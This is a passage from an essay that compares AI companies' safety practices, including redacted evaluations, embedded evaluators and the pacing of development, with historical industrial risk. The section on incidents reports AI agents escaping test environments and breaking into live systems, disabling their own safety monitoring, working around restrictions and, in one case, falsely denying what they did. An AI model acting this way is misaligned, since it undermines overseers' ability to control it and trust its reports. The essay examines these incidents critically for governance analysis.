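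AI safety measures most resemble the old committees in their secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Lorica (2026) summarises the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. After eleven weeks of work and about fifteen interviews, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. It tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

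Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR did the work under terms that let the company remove anything not already public, which are broader than those for its embedded staff. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused to supply the full report when Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, asked about the redactions. She said the missing material could speed up other AI developers, and accepted that leaving it out "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

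AI companies may be sincere when they say they redact safety evidence to prevent harm. Publishing the method for training a better model could make the AI race more dangerous, whereas publishing the vaccine committee's accident records would not have created that kind of risk. But the same redactions protect trade secrets, and readers can't tell which motive decided a particular case. A parliamentary committee or a regulator could read the evidence in private, as governments already do with military secrets.

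Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators' findings carry little weight in decisions. METR can publish a warning but cannot stop a training run. The strongest evidence that evaluators reduce danger would be a company publicly stating that it had postponed or changed a model because of their findings.

### Explaining what went wrong

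In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing combined several security flaws to escape their test environment and broke into live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. The company said this might be "benign" over-persistence (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026).

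Blaming an incident on "misconfiguration" is convenient, much like blaming a careless fireman in French reports on boiler explosions, because staff can correct a setting and keep using the same model. The term "over-persistence" makes a model that disabled its own monitoring seem merely too eager to finish its task.

The companies went beyond these explanations. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that its models' behavior had been misaligned, meaning contrary to their developers' intentions, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. OpenAI admitted it had no satisfying explanation for its two cases. This is a good sign, since the French boiler engineers rarely admitted as much.

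Anthropic's later disclosures make it doubtful that a wrong setting was the whole cause and that correcting it would end the problem. In October the company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This response is consistent with a problem in the models as well as in the settings.

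Outside investigators would help, particularly because an AI agent, unlike a boiler, can hide evidence. One of the OpenAI agents falsely denied what it had done, and METR has warned that AI systems are starting to cover up their misbehaviour. Barkett and colleagues suggest copying the American body that investigates air crashes, which is independent of the airlines and their regulator and publishes its findings in full. They also want an anonymous, no-fault reporting system like aviation's.

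### The strongest case for disinhibition

In Fressoz's cases, neighbours often raised the alarm and manufacturers or academicians answered it. Some AI companies now both raise the alarm and answer it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists loss of control, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the dangers of the technology his company builds. He argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, but that building it too fast would be reckless. He therefore calls Anthropic's approach "a middle way".

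Any company with a competitor can use this reasoning. It could also be correct, since a careful builder might be better than a careless one. The danger is that a company that wrongly believes itself careful can make the same argument. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but outsiders can hold the company to that only if they know what evidence would change its mind.

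*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* explains how a company could come to accept a danger without deciding to. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance by studying the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but NASA took each safe return as evidence that the erosion was tolerable. By the night before *Challenger*'s last launch, the engineers who wanted a delay had to prove that flying was unsafe, whereas previously others would have had to prove it safe.

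Barkett and colleagues find four mechanisms in *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island accident and the 737 MAX crashes, and see all four at AI companies:

- Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- People take the absence of a disaster as proof of safety.
- Warnings don't reach the people who make decisions.
- Supervisors come to depend on the organisations they supervise.

A safety team can sincerely follow every procedure while the level of danger that everyone accepts gradually rises. This helps with the ambiguity about intent in Fressoz's definition, because nobody involved has to be cynical.

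Like *Happy Apocalypse*, the paper selects its cases by outcome, so it leaves out organisations that worked under pressure without an accident. Barkett and colleagues concede that the evidence from AI companies fits learning as well as drift, and propose a way to distinguish them. If companies are learning, they should revise their safety frameworks after new safety information, and the thresholds should become stricter or more precise. If standards are drifting, revisions should follow rivals' releases, and the language should become more permissive. The revision histories are public, but the researchers leave counting the revisions to future work.

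The modelled effect of Anthropic's recent slowdown is the most striking evidence for disinhibition. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). A likely reason for the small effect is that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and its competitors have not stopped.

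Anthropic also promised not to use each new frontier model for research on better models during the first 14 days after training. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the shortest Amodei proposes for a law, would delay it by 126 days. The delays are longer than the waits because a company has to wait again with every new model. Amodei had hoped to gain "even an extra year or two", but the 60-day rule would gain about four months.

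Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In this comparison, the September essay had seemed to offer to slow down from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, but Häggström thinks the November essay offers to slow down only to 85. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement.

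These estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's own model of how AI research will speed up, and the group favours a pause. The figures would change if research sped up less than the model assumes. Amodei also called the 14-day rule an experiment and a small first step. Even so, a measure that gives up six weeks and gains three days may reassure the public far more than it reduces the danger.

### Evidence against it

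Unlike the soda makers and gas companies in Fressoz's cases, AI companies have kept some of their products from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a model with unusual hacking ability to selected organisations that could use it to secure their software. It has since paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones.

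Withholding a model protects the public from people who would misuse it, but offers less protection from a model that its own developers cannot control. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Tests of the finished product could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened earlier in development.

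The forced withdrawal in June is better evidence that a released model is not yet a fait accompli. The government made a leading company withdraw its best products within days of launch, and *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds that it then restricted OpenAI's too. Few nineteenth-century manufacturers lost a finished product so quickly. The models came back three weeks later, but with filters that an agency had approved.

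Many employees have objected openly. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 people at AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development, though they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Vaccinators in Napoleonic France had less freedom to dissent, since those who publicised accidents risked losing the right to practise. Dissent can still be risky, however. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The researchers accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, while OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

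The heads of the companies have also asked for limits on themselves. Within a day of Amodei's September essay, the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company backed the call to slow down. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had already opposed a slowdown. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the five principles that Amodei wants in law, which cover risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development overall.

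Chaptal also asked for national rules in 1804, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they govern. But Chaptal wanted to take away a magistrate's power to close a factory, whereas Amodei wants to give the government the power to block a dangerous training run. Established companies could still benefit from Amodei's plan, because heavy testing requirements are harder for small competitors to meet. The proposal should be judged by whether Anthropic still supports a bill that lets officials block the company's own training runs.

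Lifland considers the essay a step in the right direction but not enough. The AI Futures Project wants a pause as soon as possible, then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. It disagrees with Amodei mainly about time. Amodei appears to think that the risks could become very small if the United States makes the right choices, while Lifland expects that to take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China.

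### The charge that extinction warnings serve the industry

Fressoz's devices reassure people, but some critics think that AI companies profit from alarming them. An early version of this criticism appeared after the first international AI safety summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece from a Dutch research programme, argues that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from harms that researchers have already documented. It quotes Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, who calls a safe frontier model an "oxymoron" because software becomes unsafe when it is too complex for anyone to vouch for. The piece also warns that licensing would help AI companies hide their products from scrutiny, and compares the companies to an American peanut company whose boss had staff retest contaminated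 peanuts until they passed.

*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies' warnings of disaster with earlier industry strategies. In December 1953 the heads of American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them, and the nuclear industry always played down the risk of disaster. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead emphasise a future disaster to make present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and to make themselves seem the only ones able to handle the danger. He adds that Musk and other executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 did not observe it.

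Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the companies' warning about extinction and praised their voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril doubts that the companies planned this in secret and thinks they noticed what worked. But the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, with rules on present uses of AI, so the warnings did not prevent the regulation he thinks they were designed to avoid.

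Amodei answers that Anthropic has warned of danger and argued for regulation even when this led people to accuse it of hype and regulatory capture. That reply is weak on its own, because a company can gain from a reputation for candour. A better reply is that many people who give the same warning have no AI model to sell and want the companies to stop, as Häggström does, or to pause, as Christiano and Lifland do. A company that only wanted publicity would also have little reason to suggest that the government should be able to block its training runs.

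A warning can be true whatever the motive behind it. La Condamine overstated the danger of smallpox, and inoculators who frightened people about it earned fees from the remedy, but smallpox did kill a large share of the population. Kayser-Bril's point about what gets neglected is stronger. He notes that Meta and YouTube, accused in court of designing addictive products, used the old argument that the evidence was too weak. A company can therefore warn of extinction while disputing a harm it could be sued for. Governments need not choose between the two kinds of danger, and the break-ins of 2026 are both present harms and evidence about loss of control.

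### Where the comparison breaks down

In Fressoz's cases, the people who profited usually said that the danger was small. Historians could compare their reassurances with the neighbours' complaints and see what interest each side had. With AI, some of the most serious warnings come from the companies that make it, which also hold most of the evidence. Barkett and colleagues argue that the expertise needed to judge frontier models develops mainly inside those companies. In 1823 an academician with no shares in gas could study a gasholder as closely as Pauwels could. Today an outsider who wants to study a frontier model needs the company's permission, its computers and sometimes its approval to publish, so even an honest evaluator depends on the company more than the Academy depended on Pauwels.

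Harms from AI may also spread further than fumes or flying metal. The people at risk from a soda works lived nearby and could object, sue and receive compensation, although the law unfairly limited their rights. A model that helps someone release a disease could harm people in countries with no say over the company. Compensation is also possible only if both the people who owe it and the people entitled to it survive.

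The most important difference is whether mistakes can be corrected. People corrected most of the mistakes in Fressoz's cases, though often too slowly. Boiler explosions were frequent enough for engineers and insurers to learn from them. Barkett and colleagues worry that a large AI failure might be impossible to recover from and too hard to understand to learn from. If people lost control of a system that could resist them, writing a better safety framework afterwards would be useless.

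People disagree about whether that could happen. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI is a normal technology, companies and governments will have time to learn from accidents, and the comparison with boilers is a good one. If Christiano is right, they may have less than a year, whereas French vaccinators took about forty years to give up the arm-to-arm method after a report that it had spread syphilis. After the known AI incidents so far, people have still been able to investigate, cut off internet access and change the tests. As long as they can do so, evaluators, audits and reporting rules can work in the same gradual way.
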